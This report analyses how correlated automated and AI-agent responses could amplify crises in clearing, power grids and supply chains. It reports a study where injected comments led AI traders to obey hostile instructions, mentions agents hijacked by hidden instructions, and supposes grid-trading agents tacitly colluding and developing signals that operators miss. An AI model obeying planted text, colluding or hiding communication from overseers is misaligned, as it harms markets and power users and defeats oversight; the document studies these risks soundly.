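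When the counts appeared beside songs in random order, the models' choices strayed about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's had in an earlier experiment. When the most popular songs came first, they strayed about four times as far. In that version, for every model, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough because the people had listened to music and downloaded it.

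Prices may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of test. When many traders buy an asset, its price rises, which gives the next trader a reason not to copy them, but recommending a popular song is no more expensive than recommending an unpopular one. A bank deciding whether to keep paying a troubled counterparty is in some ways closer to the song experiment, because no rising price discourages it from following banks that have stopped paying.

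#### Selling together without copying

Traders can also sell at the same time because they read the same news and reached the same conclusion. Hansen and Lee exclude this from their definition of herding, so their result does not rule it out.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models 64 market situations and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated between models, and more strongly so for more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such traders could at best halve the variance of one trader's behaviour, which is about the reduction that two independent traders would provide.

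This similarity helped when the information was right. In a simulated market, prices stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced random ones. Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the agents' estimate of the value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect came from agents obeying hostile text rather than judging poorly. A false rumour without instructions might do less damage.

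Evidence from agents handling real money is limited but suggestive. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) followed AI agents that traded cryptocurrency tokens and could not communicate with one another. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten of them sold the same token within ten minutes. The study does not isolate a cause. The agents might have reacted to the same price drop or followed similar instructions from their owners.

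*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, concludes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. For clearing, whether agents sell at the same time matters more than whether they copy one another, so the worrying work of Ross and colleagues matters more than the reassuring work of Hansen and Lee. The Bank of England is simulating how herding by AI agents could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

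### Could AI make a crisis faster?

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could strain clearing and payments. Danielsson says a bank seeks profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 but cares mostly about survival on the remaining day. It then has to choose whether to stay or to run, which means selling assets and withdrawing funding. The first to run gets the best prices. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura moved more slowly and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

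A bank does not need to be sure of a crisis before it runs. Suppose running costs it $2 million in lost profit if the alarm is false, and saves it $40 million if the crisis is real. If p is the chance of a crisis, running pays when

p × 40 > (1 − p) × 2, or p > 4.8%

This holds for both people and machines. But people may take a day to agree that the chance has passed 5%, while AI systems could do so within seconds, and at many banks at once if they use similar models. They would not have to communicate, because each could infer the others' decisions from falling prices. Danielsson expects crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to take minutes or hours.

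If AI agents speed up a run, the official response could come too late. A central bank that needs six hours to arrange emergency loans can stop a run that takes two days but not one that takes forty minutes. A bank's AI agent also has more reason to withdraw funds if it predicts that help will arrive too late, which makes a crisis more likely.

AI may, however, stay in the market during a shock. Danielsson accepts that an AI that classified a shock as minor would keep lending, or even buy, and so calm the market. Hansen and Lee's results suggest that AI might also prevent some of the bubbles whose collapse starts a crisis. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of algorithm for the European Central Bank and found that stability depended on which type made the decisions.

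The timetable of clearing also offers some protection. However fast an agent acts, members pay margin when the CCP calls for it, and large payments can move only while the payment system is open. But asset sales follow no such timetable, and Danielsson warns that settlement windows and default waterfalls can themselves amplify a shock.

Fast crashes also predate AI agents. Danielsson's own examples include the crash of October 1987, to which automatic selling programs contributed, and the losses of August 2007, when funds with the same strategies sold together. These cases support his mechanism but weaken the claim that it needs AI. The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the size is a guess because none of the experiments reproduces a crisis in which banks, a CCP and a central bank all react.

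### When an agent commits its firm by mistake

Speed also leaves less time to stop a wrong order. Suppose Dealer A's agent sells 10,000 units instead of 100. The CCP has now bought those units from Dealer A and sold them to other members. If it cancelled only Dealer A's side, it would owe the other members 10,000 units it didn't have. Dealer A therefore has to buy back the extra 9,900 units in the market. If the price has risen by $1, it loses $9,900. Until it buys them back, it must also post initial margin of $6 on each extra unit, or $59,400, which is six times the loss.

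Exchanges can often cancel trades at obviously wrong prices if a member complains quickly. An order of the wrong size at a normal price would be harder to challenge.

Payments have a stricter limit, called settlement finality. Once a payment is final under the system's rules, the sender cannot revoke it, even in insolvency. Suppose Bank A's agent pays Bank B $10 million by mistake, and B uses the money to pay C. If A could reverse its payment, B would be $10 million short, and C might be affected too. Finality prevents this contagion by leaving A to recover the money from B.

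In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) divide a payment into intent, authorization and settlement. According to Payment Expert's *IMF warns against ‘intelligent’ payments as AI agents gain ground* (2026), they expect AI to change how payments begin but want the core infrastructure to stay rule-based to preserve trust and legal certainty. This is good advice for settlement, but it does not help Dealer A, whose agent got the intent wrong and used valid permissions to send the order. A rule-based system would settle that order as reliably as a correct one.

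Dealer A would almost certainly be liable to the CCP. Clearing rules generally treat an instruction sent with a member's credentials as the member's own, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Otherwise, any member could escape a losing trade by blaming its agent. Dealer A would probably be liable even if an attacker had hijacked the agent with a hidden instruction, because the CCP would see only valid credentials.

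It is less clear how Dealer A could share the loss. Its claim against the agent's vendor depends on their contract, and software contracts often limit compensation to the fees paid. If Dealer A pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million, such a limit would leave it with at least $4.9 million of the loss. Dealer A would also have to prove whose fault the error was. Even a successful claim could take years, while Dealer A must pay margin to the CCP the same day.

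## How could identical automated responses destabilise a power grid?

Equipment on a power grid can react to a disturbance within a few hundredths of a second, whereas a clearing member usually has hours to find the cash for a margin call. Every similar device nearby can react just as quickly, because the same change in voltage reaches them all at almost the same moment. This makes correlated responses easier to observe on grids than in clearing.

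The best-documented cases come from northern Virginia, where data centres have repeatedly disconnected from the grid at the same time, and from Germany, where a rule could have switched off several gigawatts of solar power at once. Fixed settings, not AI decisions, caused the problem in both places, although some of the Virginia data centres may run AI models.

### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

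On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the failure caused a short circuit, and relays opened the breakers at both ends of the line to isolate it.

Many short circuits on overhead lines are brief because the branch or lightning that caused them is soon gone. Breakers therefore often reclose automatically to test the line. This fault was permanent, so every reclosing caused another short circuit. The breakers at the two ends each reclosed three times, once together and then separately. With the original fault, that gave nearby customers six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The utility's protection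 worked correctly every time.

Data centres prepare for voltage dips with an uninterruptible power supply, which takes over as soon as the voltage falls. In the most common designs, batteries power the computers until the voltage recovers, and the system then switches them back to the grid. Another design uses a spinning flywheel to keep a generator turning until a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

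Some sites also count voltage dips, and a typical setting moves the whole site to backup power after three within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, called this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. In a July 2024 incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. The total reduction was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

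A longer pause between attempts might have prevented most of the loss. If the breakers had waited 65 seconds before each new round, the dips would have come at roughly 0, 0.5, 65, 70, 135 and 140 seconds, with no more than two in any minute. But the line would have stayed out of service slightly longer after a temporary fault. NERC recommends that utilities consider sensitive customers when they configure automatic reclosing.

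When the data centres disconnected from the grid, power stations were producing more than customers used, and the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz. It took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 107% of normal because less power was flowing through the lines. Operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level.

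### The larger event of July 2026

Two years later the same area lost more than twice as much demand. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, which operates the largest American grid, and the Virginia utility Dominion. At 7:56 a.m. a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line. According to Dominion, badly tightened bolts had apparently let the connection overheat.

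Relays again cleared each fault as designed, within two or three cycles of the alternating current (33 to 50 milliseconds). The breakers reclosed at once, then again 16 and 21 seconds after the first fault. Three seconds later, Dominion's log records a loss of 2,970 megawatts as data centres moved to backup power. The sequence resembles the one in 2024 and would fit a rule that counts voltage dips, but the preliminary findings go no further than identifying the sites' voltage ride-through as the probable cause.

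A second group, with 1,099 megawatts of demand, left 67 seconds after the first. PJM attributes this to the first group's departure, which had pushed the voltage too high for the others. The event therefore combined two routes to a systemic fault: a correlated response, in which many sites reacted identically to the same dips, and contagion, in which their exit drove out others. High voltage may not have been the only trigger, because Dominion's log shows the line's last two reclosing attempts 15 and 10 seconds before the second group left.

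The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported the same day that sensors from Washington to Chicago had detected the voltage disturbance. PJM ordered power stations to produce less and brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; reliability rules allow 30. Capacitor banks switched off, some automatically, and operators connected reactors to lower the voltage. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

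The grid kept running, so neither event was a systemic fault, but PJM regards them as a warning. It had already seen a similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025, and its head of system operations, David Souder, called this way of operating "unsustainable", according to PJM (2026).

#### How much demand left in 2026?

Published figures for the 2026 event range from about 3,000 to more than 4,000 megawatts, mainly because they measure different things.

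| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3,779 MW | Fall in demand across all of PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's area, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 4,069 MW | Sum of the two groups, 2,970 + 1,099 MW |
| Roughly 3,000 MW | Rounded figure, close to the first group alone |

The first two figures differ by only 90 megawatts. Demand elsewhere in PJM could easily have risen by that much in a minute on a July morning, hiding part of the fall. The sum of the two groups would be too high if some sites in the first group had already returned to the grid when the second group left it. Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives the lowest figure, which may cover only the first group.

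PJM's rounded total of 3,800 megawatts is the best figure to use because it measures the net change that power stations had to correct. It was almost 4% of PJM's demand at the time. In Dominion's area, the loss was 22% of demand.

PJM's data show that almost the whole fall had happened by 7:56:45, but in Dominion's log the second group left at 7:57:40. One set of timestamps may lag behind the other, and the preliminary findings do not explain the difference.

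### Why did so many sites make the same choice?

In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia blames companies' reuse of the same reference designs from one campus to the next, which left thousands of protective devices with nearly the same settings, though no single setting was wrong. Savalia designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services but writes in a personal capacity, and he is more critical of his own industry than of the utilities.

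Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while a crash can cost it a great deal, so a cautious engineer will also choose to disconnect from the grid early. When data centres were few, the resulting disruption to the grid was too small for anyone to notice, but they now account for 27% of Dominion's record demand. Their concentration in two districts increases the risk, because a voltage dip is deepest near the fault and one faulty line can affect many of them.

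Ride-through requirements would change the shared rule. Under the proposal in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a data centre could cut its consumption during a deep voltage dip but would have to return to more than 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Dominion already requires large electronic customers to withstand at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely matches what happened in 2024.

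PJM (2026) filed its proposal with the federal regulator in November and argues that the proposal would have reduced the effects of the July event. This is plausible, since if sites had returned within two seconds, voltage would have had little time to rise and disconnect the second group. But some existing sites may be unable to comply. Savalia warns that some equipment lacks the capability and that some design changes would take years.

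When large customers disconnect during a fault, their later reconnection can be just as disruptive. Ten minutes after the 2026 fault, PJM had reduced generation to match the lower demand. If all 3,800 megawatts of demand had then returned in the same second, the grid would have faced a shortage as large as the original surplus. NERC therefore wants agreements with large customers to limit how fast they reconnect. PJM plans to develop its own limits in 2027.

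### How fast does the frequency change?

The same loss is far more dangerous on a small grid than on a large one. The approximation used earlier for a failed power station also works for a sudden loss of demand, except that the frequency then rises:

rate of change of frequency ≈ f × P / (2 × H × S)

As before, f is the normal frequency, P is the imbalance, H is the inertia constant in seconds, and S is the combined rating of the running generators, here in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), a unit for the capacity of electrical equipment.

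For a loss of 3.8 gigawatts of demand on a 60-hertz grid with an H of 4 seconds, the formula gives

60 × 3.8 / (2 × 4 × 400) ≈ 0.07 hertz per second in a 400 GVA system

60 × 3.8 / (2 × 4 × 60) ≈ 0.48 hertz per second in a 60 GVA system

Under PJM's proposal, data centres would keep operating normally at up to 61.2 hertz. If nothing slowed the rise in frequency, the larger system would take about 17 seconds to reach that level and the smaller one only 2.5. Power stations need a few seconds to reduce their output, so the larger system has time to respond but the smaller one has very little. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotors, so they add nothing to H unless their electronics imitate one. If H in the smaller system fell from 4 seconds to 2, the frequency would rise by 0.95 hertz per second.

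PJM is part of the Eastern Interconnection, a synchronised grid that covers most of eastern North America, so that larger grid is the closer comparison. The real rise was also slower than the formula suggests because the data centres did not all disconnect at once.

The two Virginia events allow a rough estimate of the remaining safety margin. Frequency rose by about 0.031 hertz for each gigawatt of demand lost in 2024, and by 0.024 in 2026. At those rates, a loss of about 40 to 50 gigawatts would push it to 61.2 hertz. PJM now serves around 10 gigawatts of large data centres and similar customers, and forecasts up to 30 more by 2030. The extrapolation is crude, because reserves could run out and other equipment could disconnect earlier. Even so, voltage looks like the more immediate danger in Virginia, because it acts locally and, by PJM's account, has already caused a second wave of disconnections.

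### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

A voltage dip fades with distance, but a change in frequency reaches every device on a connected grid. A badly chosen frequency setting can therefore trigger equipment across a whole country.

Under German requirements from 2005 and 2006, small generators on local networks, including solar panels, had to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. The rule made sense for a single generator, since a high frequency means the grid has too much power. The rule was harmless at first because Germany had little solar power. By 2012 the country had about 31 gigawatts, some 70% of it on local networks, according to Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys.

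The German economics ministry (BMWi) page *Grid-related ancillary services* cites a study which found that about 9 gigawatts of solar power could shut down at once, while the European grid's reserve could replace only 3. If a surplus of 2 gigawatts pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz at noon, those panels would shut down together and leave a shortage of 7 gigawatts, more than twice the reserve. Döring gives a higher worst case of 14 gigawatts.

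Germany's grid frequency rarely reached 50.2 hertz, but Döring notes that it did so during Italy's blackout in 2003, when the rest of Europe suddenly had a surplus of power that Italy could no longer import, and again during a European grid failure in 2006. Both events happened at night, when solar panels produce no power.

Correcting the rule was slow and expensive. FNN, a German technical forum for grid operators and manufacturers, estimated in its *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) that installers would have to change about 315,000 solar systems at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. That is roughly €200 to €560 each, mostly for new software or a different setting. Small rooftop systems were exempt. Installers usually had to visit in person because remote changes were often possible only for much larger systems. FNN expected the work to take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 systems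 a month.

The government ordered the retrofit in July 2012, with a deadline of the end of 2014. Grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to cooperate, and pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported delays. Another study had found a similar problem at low frequencies. If the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, wind, biomass and other plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would disconnect when the grid was already short of power. In December 2014, the government approved a rule change for about 21,000 of those facilities.

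Engineers solved the 50.2-hertz problem by replacing the sudden cut-off with a gradual one. Suppose solar panels began to reduce their output at 50.2 hertz and reached zero at 51.2. At 50.3 hertz, 9 gigawatts of panels would cut their output by 0.9 gigawatts instead of 9. If that corrected the surplus, they would cut no further. FNN also proposed giving different types of equipment different cut-off frequencies, which would divide one large step into many small ones.

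Gradual reduction of output has been mandatory for new solar equipment across Europe since 2018, and Clean Energy Wire reports that it has helped to stabilise the frequency. The panels still follow the same rule and respond to the same signal, so an identical response can help a grid if its size matches the problem.

PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu draws the same comparison with Virginia. American wind and solar equipment once had settings that disconnected it during minor disturbances, and data centres now have the same fault on the demand side. In both countries, engineers chose the settings while the industry was still too small to matter.

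### Five hundred chargers at the same cheap hour

AI agents that buy electricity for homes could cause a similar jump on a local network. Suppose 500 households have an agent that charges the car when power is cheapest, and the cheap rate begins at midnight. If every agent starts a 7-kilowatt charger at that moment, demand rises by

500 × 7 kW = 3.5 MW

Each car needs two hours of charging, so together they need 7 megawatt-hours. If they spread this evenly over eight hours, the average demand is only 0.875 megawatts. They could do this by charging in four groups of 125, one after another.

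British law already requires electric vehicle chargers to stagger their responses. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) make each charger wait, by default, for a random time of up to 600 seconds, set to the nearest second. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum delay to be changed remotely.

The delay slows the jump but barely lowers the peak:

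| How the 500 cars charge | Highest demand | How demand rises |
|---|---|---|
| All start at midnight | 3.5 MW | Within seconds |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 3.5 MW | Over 10 minutes |
| Random delay of up to 30 minutes | 3.5 MW | Over 30 minutes |
| Four groups over eight hours | 0.875 MW | In one step, then stays level |

With a ten-minute delay, one charger starts every 1.2 seconds on average. This spacing protects the frequency when millions of devices react to one price, because power stations can follow a steady rise. With the same delay, the 200,000 home batteries in the earlier example would have added their 1 gigawatt of demand at about 1.7 megawatts per second. But after ten minutes, all 500 cars are still charging together. A local transformer with 2 megawatts to spare would overload in any of the first three cases.

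The delay does not apply while a charger is providing demand-response services, according to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a page from the charger manufacturer myenergi. This exception is sensible if the grid needs help immediately, but the company directing the chargers then has to stagger them itself, and such a company is likely to use AI agents.

The UK government's *Consultation draft Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would extend the random delay to electric heating and home batteries. In its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero planned to put the final rules before Parliament in 2026.

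### What changes when the agents learn?

Regulators can find a fixed setting and order its owner to change it, but a learning agent could develop the same behaviour without such a setting. Suppose an agent controls a data centre's backup power and tries to keep its owner's costs low. Staying connected during a voltage dip carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 million in damage, an expected cost of $1,000. Switching to backup costs $200. The agent will learn to switch every time, and so will agents at other companies with the same costs, even if they use unrelated models. A charge of more than $800 for each unnecessary disconnection would make staying connected cheaper.

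Agents that learn from prices could also keep switching charging times together. Suppose the 500 cars can charge at midnight or at three in the morning, and each agent chooses the slot that was less crowded the night before. If all of them charge at midnight on Monday, they all move to three o'clock on Tuesday and back to midnight on Wednesday, so the 3.5-megawatt peak never shrinks. If each agent in the more crowded slot instead had a 10% chance of moving each night, the two groups would be nearly equal after about a week.

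Darius and colleagues explore such interactions in a scenario about a smart grid, a power network in which software agents manage and trade electricity. In one pattern, herding, trading agents move together and make prices swing. In another, tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. For example, two battery fleets might each learn that cutting its evening price only leads the other to do the same.

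Agents could also develop signals that nobody designed, a pattern called emergent communication. One fleet might end its bids in a particular digit whenever it was about to hold back power, and another might learn to respond. Operators could read every bid and still miss the signal. In the scenario, differences between agents also cause chaotic prices, so using a variety of models would not necessarily keep prices stable.

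This scenario is hypothetical, as is Darius and colleagues' opening example of an error that blacks out a smart grid and halts society. They describe their method as exploratory. The patterns are worth testing for, but the study gives no basis for estimating how often they would occur. Collusion would mainly raise bills, unless the sellers held back power that the grid needed as a reserve, while herding could change demand faster than power stations can adjust.

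Since 2019 the French transmission operator RTE has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which an AI agent reroutes power through a simulated grid as demand changes and lines fail. Trained agents have kept the grid running in situations where doing nothing would have caused a blackout. This is evidence that AI could help control-room staff, who cannot check every possible combination of switches in a few minutes. But one agent controls the whole grid in these competitions, so they do not test what happens when thousands of separate agents react to one another.

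CityLearn, a simulator from researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, comes closer to the problem of the 500 chargers. Its agents control energy storage in a group of buildings, and they can be scored on cost, the group's peak demand and how abruptly the group's demand changes. An agent scored only on its own building's bill has no incentive to avoid the cheap hour that all the others have chosen.

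A single agent that scheduled all 500 chargers could do better than a random delay. It could learn when each household usually leaves in the morning, put the early drivers in the first group and keep demand near 0.875 megawatts all night. The local network would then depend on that agent. If the agent lost its connection just before midnight and the chargers were programmed to start immediately when they received no instructions, all 3.5 megawatts of demand would begin at the same time.

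## How could ordering agents turn a small disruption into a shortage?

Swings in orders can grow along a supply chain over several weeks, because each firm reacts late to orders that already include its customers' guesses about demand. This is called the bullwhip effect, and researchers measure it by dividing the variance of a firm's orders by the variance of demand. A ratio above 1 means the firm has added swings of its own.

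### Why orders swing more than sales

In 1997, Hau Lee and colleagues traced the effect to four causes: forecasting, batching, price changes and rationing (recounted in Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026, *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*). If the kettle shop sells exactly 100 kettles a week but batches its orders, buying 400 every fourth week to fill a truck, the distributor sees demand of 400, 0, 0 and 0. A price promotion has a similar effect, because the shop buys several weeks' stock at the lower price and then nothing. When stock is rationed in a shortage, a buyer who expects to receive half of each order has a reason to order double.

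Forecasting is less obvious, because it causes swings even when every firm follows a sensible rule. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how large they are. Suppose a firm forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods, and aims to have enough stock, on hand and on order, to cover a lead time of L periods. Each period it replaces what it sold and adjusts its target to the new forecast. The average gains the latest period and loses the oldest, so

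order = latest demand + (L / p) × (latest demand − demand p periods earlier)

If demand is uncorrelated over time, the variances of the two terms in demand add up:

order variance / demand variance ≥ (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

This is a lower bound because a firm that keeps re-estimating its safety stock adds more variation. With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is at least 2.12.

Suppose the kettle shop sells 110 kettles one week instead of 100. Its five-week average rises by 2 and its two-week target by 4, so it orders 114. The distributor applies the same rule to that order and asks the factory for about 120, and the factory orders parts for about 127. A 10% rise in the shop's sales has become a 27% rise in orders for the component maker. Five weeks later, when the busy week drops out of the shop's average, the shop orders only 96, and the drop in orders grows at each step back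 to the component maker.

Sharing sales data helps because the distributor no longer mistakes the shop's stock adjustment for customer demand. The lead times still add up, so some amplification remains:

| Stages, each with L = 2 and p = 5 | Each forecasts from the orders it receives | All forecast from the shop's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 9.53 | 6.28 |

With the kettle chain's earlier lead times of two, four and ten weeks, the ratio after three stages would be at least 107 without shared sales data and 28 with it.

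AI could raise or lower these numbers. A model that reacts quickly to new data behaves like a short average. With p = 2, each stage multiplies the variance by 5, and three stages multiply it by 125. A model that correctly treated the busy week as random variation would leave its forecast at 100 and order exactly what the shop had sold, which gives a ratio of 1.

### Agents in the beer game

Researchers usually study the bullwhip effect with the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much to order, and they pay for the stock they hold and for orders they cannot yet fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players cannot talk to each other.

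In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to copies of one model. They ran the 25-week game 30 times for each setup and compared the costs with those of 12 groups of students at Georgia Tech. With no help, the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower than the students' and GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower, but older models had costs about twice as high as the students'. Students are a fair comparison because earlier studies found that experienced managers get similar results.

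GPT-5 mini's worst run cost 8,644, more than twice its mean of 3,927. In a test with Qwen-3 4B, customer demand was identical in every run, so the differences between runs came from the agents. A slightly larger order in week 3 changes the stock and backlog that the next decision depends on, and the gap between runs grew over time and up the supply chain. Asking the model 100 times and taking its most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy, so repeated answers reproduce the same weakness.

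Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A five-week history with an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Data on other firms' stock often made the bullwhip effect worse. But in an older experiment with people, described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), sharing stock data reduced the effect without eliminating it.

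In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), agents playing a similar game could post public messages. None proposed a side payment, and they mostly used the messages to share their orders, stock and forecasts. Despite this sharing, order variance was 7 to 25 times demand variance at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. A standard rule that restocks to a target level produced ratios of 6 to 7 at the retailer and 41 to 120 at the supplier. The agents' orders varied so much mainly because they were batched into fewer, larger ones. Two of the three models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, although the game gave no discount for large orders.

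This pilot used small models and three demand sequences, and reruns with the same demand changed a company's ratio by a factor of up to 17. The results are too noisy to show how any one model responds to the fire at the supplier's plant, which Amar added to half the games. Customers were largely unaffected, since the retailers filled at least 94% of demand in every game.

### A warning that raised costs

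Joo and colleagues tested newer models on a disruption that might not happen. Their supply chain had an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with a port between the factory and the importer. Copies of one model ran all four companies, and none could see the others' stock. On day 11, every company received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update either raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%.

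A typhoon that might close the port calls for only a small response. Customers buy 4 units a day, so a closure would deprive the importer of 12 units, and the expected loss is 6. Joo and colleagues first simulated a standard ordering rule 1,000 times. When only the importer raised its target, an increase of 3 units reduced the chain's expected cost by 6.3, while an increase of 6 hardly changed it. When all four companies raised their targets by 6 units, the cost rose by 62.8, which is more than the typhoon would have cost an unprepared chain on average. The wholesaler and retailer had drawn stock away from the importer, the only company the closure would cut off.

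They then ran the AI agents on ten demand sequences. The table compares the agents with the standard rule, in which only the importer prepares, and with a rule that imitates human players of the beer game.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Change in expected cost from the warning | Extra orders when the update says 70%, relative to the standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 593 | −2 | 1.0 |
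| Human-like rule | 1,284 | −6 | Not reported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 | 2.4 |

In normal weather, every model's chain cost less to run than one using the human-like rule, but none cost less than one using the standard rule. The warning raised the average cost of all four AI chains. Costs rose on all ten demand sequences for Opus and Sonnet, but the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Even when the port did close, the warning did not lower any AI chain's average cost.

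Sonnet's chain came closest to turning the disruption into a shortage. When the update pointed towards a closure and the port closed, its wholesaler ordered more than usual before and during the closure. The importer ran out, and its backlog rose from 64 to 191 unit-days (one unit owed for one day). Sonnet also took little account of goods already on the way. If a shop needs 100 kettles and has 100 in transit, an agent that counts only a quarter of them orders another 75, and may do the same the next day. Sonnet's agents counted at most 27% of such goods, compared with 47% to 90% for the other models and 34% for people in an earlier study.

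These simulations used one product, one wording of the instructions and models set to reason only briefly. Each chain also ran on a single model, so the experiment cannot separate the harm of sharing a model from the harm of overreacting. But *ShortageSim* (2025) found a similar effect in a simulated drug market, where early alerts led AI buyers to stockpile more and made shortages harder to resolve.

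### When every buyer has the same second choice

Buyers can also create a shortage by all choosing the same backup supplier. Suppose 20 kettle factories each buy 1,500 thermostats a week from the same maker, and a fire shuts that maker down. Three other makers, B, C and D, can each supply an extra 10,000 a week, together exactly the 30,000 the factories need. If all 20 purchasing agents use the same model and the same supplier ratings, they may all rank B first and order from it. B can then fill only a third of the orders, while C and D have capacity to spare.

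A shortage can occur even if the rankings only partly match. If 40% of the demand follows the shared ranking and the rest is spread evenly, B receives orders for 18,000 thermostats and the factories are 8,000 short.

How long the shortage lasts depends on how soon B tells buyers it is full. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, a firm learns immediately that its first choice is taken and hires the next candidate. If B's agent rejects excess orders within seconds, the buyers can try C and then D the same morning. But if B accepts every order and announces delays three weeks later, the factories may have stopped by then.

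Rationing makes this worse. B ships each factory 500 thermostats, a third of its order. An agent that has learned this pattern orders 4,500 to try to get 1,500. If all 20 agents do so, each still gets 500, but B receives orders for 90,000. It might expand its plant to fill orders that the factories will cancel as soon as the burned factory reopens.

The typhoon experiment comes closest to testing whether companies would crowd onto a substitute supplier, because several companies competed for one importer's stock. But they had no alternative suppliers, so the experiment did not test this prediction directly, and it remains only plausible.

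#### Could the agents negotiate a better outcome?

Joo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jannelli and colleagues in which agents that negotiated with one another reduced the bullwhip effect. For example, a factory with three weeks' stock of thermostats could let one with two days' stock go first in return for a lower price. B could offer a discount for a steady weekly order, which would make its production easier to plan.

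However, each factory has an incentive to understate its stock to get priority, and another firm's agent cannot check the real amount. Negotiation can also do harm if an agent's goal is too narrow. If the distributor's agent offers 5% off orders of 400 kettles, a shop's agent that looks only at the price will accept, and the shop will again order 400, 0, 0 and 0. In simulations from *The Collaboration Paradox* (2025), agents that each looked after their own company did no better than a simple fixed rule, and sometimes did worse.

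### Better forecasts and thinner stocks

Firms usually hold safety stock in proportion to their forecast error. If AI halves the kettle shop's error, the shop can cut its safety stock from 50 kettles to 25 without running out more often in ordinary weeks. But if deliveries stop, the safety stock will last less than two days instead of three and a half. The shop sees the saving every month but notices the lost protection only in a disruption.

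In simulations by Joo and colleagues, the port closure raised the cost of the lean chain, which followed the standard rule, by 19.4%, but raised the cost of the human-like chain by only 2.5% because that chain held much more stock. However, the human-like chain cost more than twice as much even when the port stayed open, so its owners would pay far more for protection than a closure would cost them.

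That result depends on the penalty for being late, which the simulation sets at only twice the cost of storing a unit for a day. A hospital drug or a spare part for a substation would justify holding much more stock. An agent told to minimise a firm's own storage and penalty costs would still cut that stock, because those costs do not include patients' losses.

Reducing order swings is not always worth the cost, either. In *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, Chen and Samroengraja (2004) ask whether doing so always benefits a supply chain. For instance, if a full truck costs little more than a half-empty one, batching some orders may be cheaper than making a steady flow of small deliveries.

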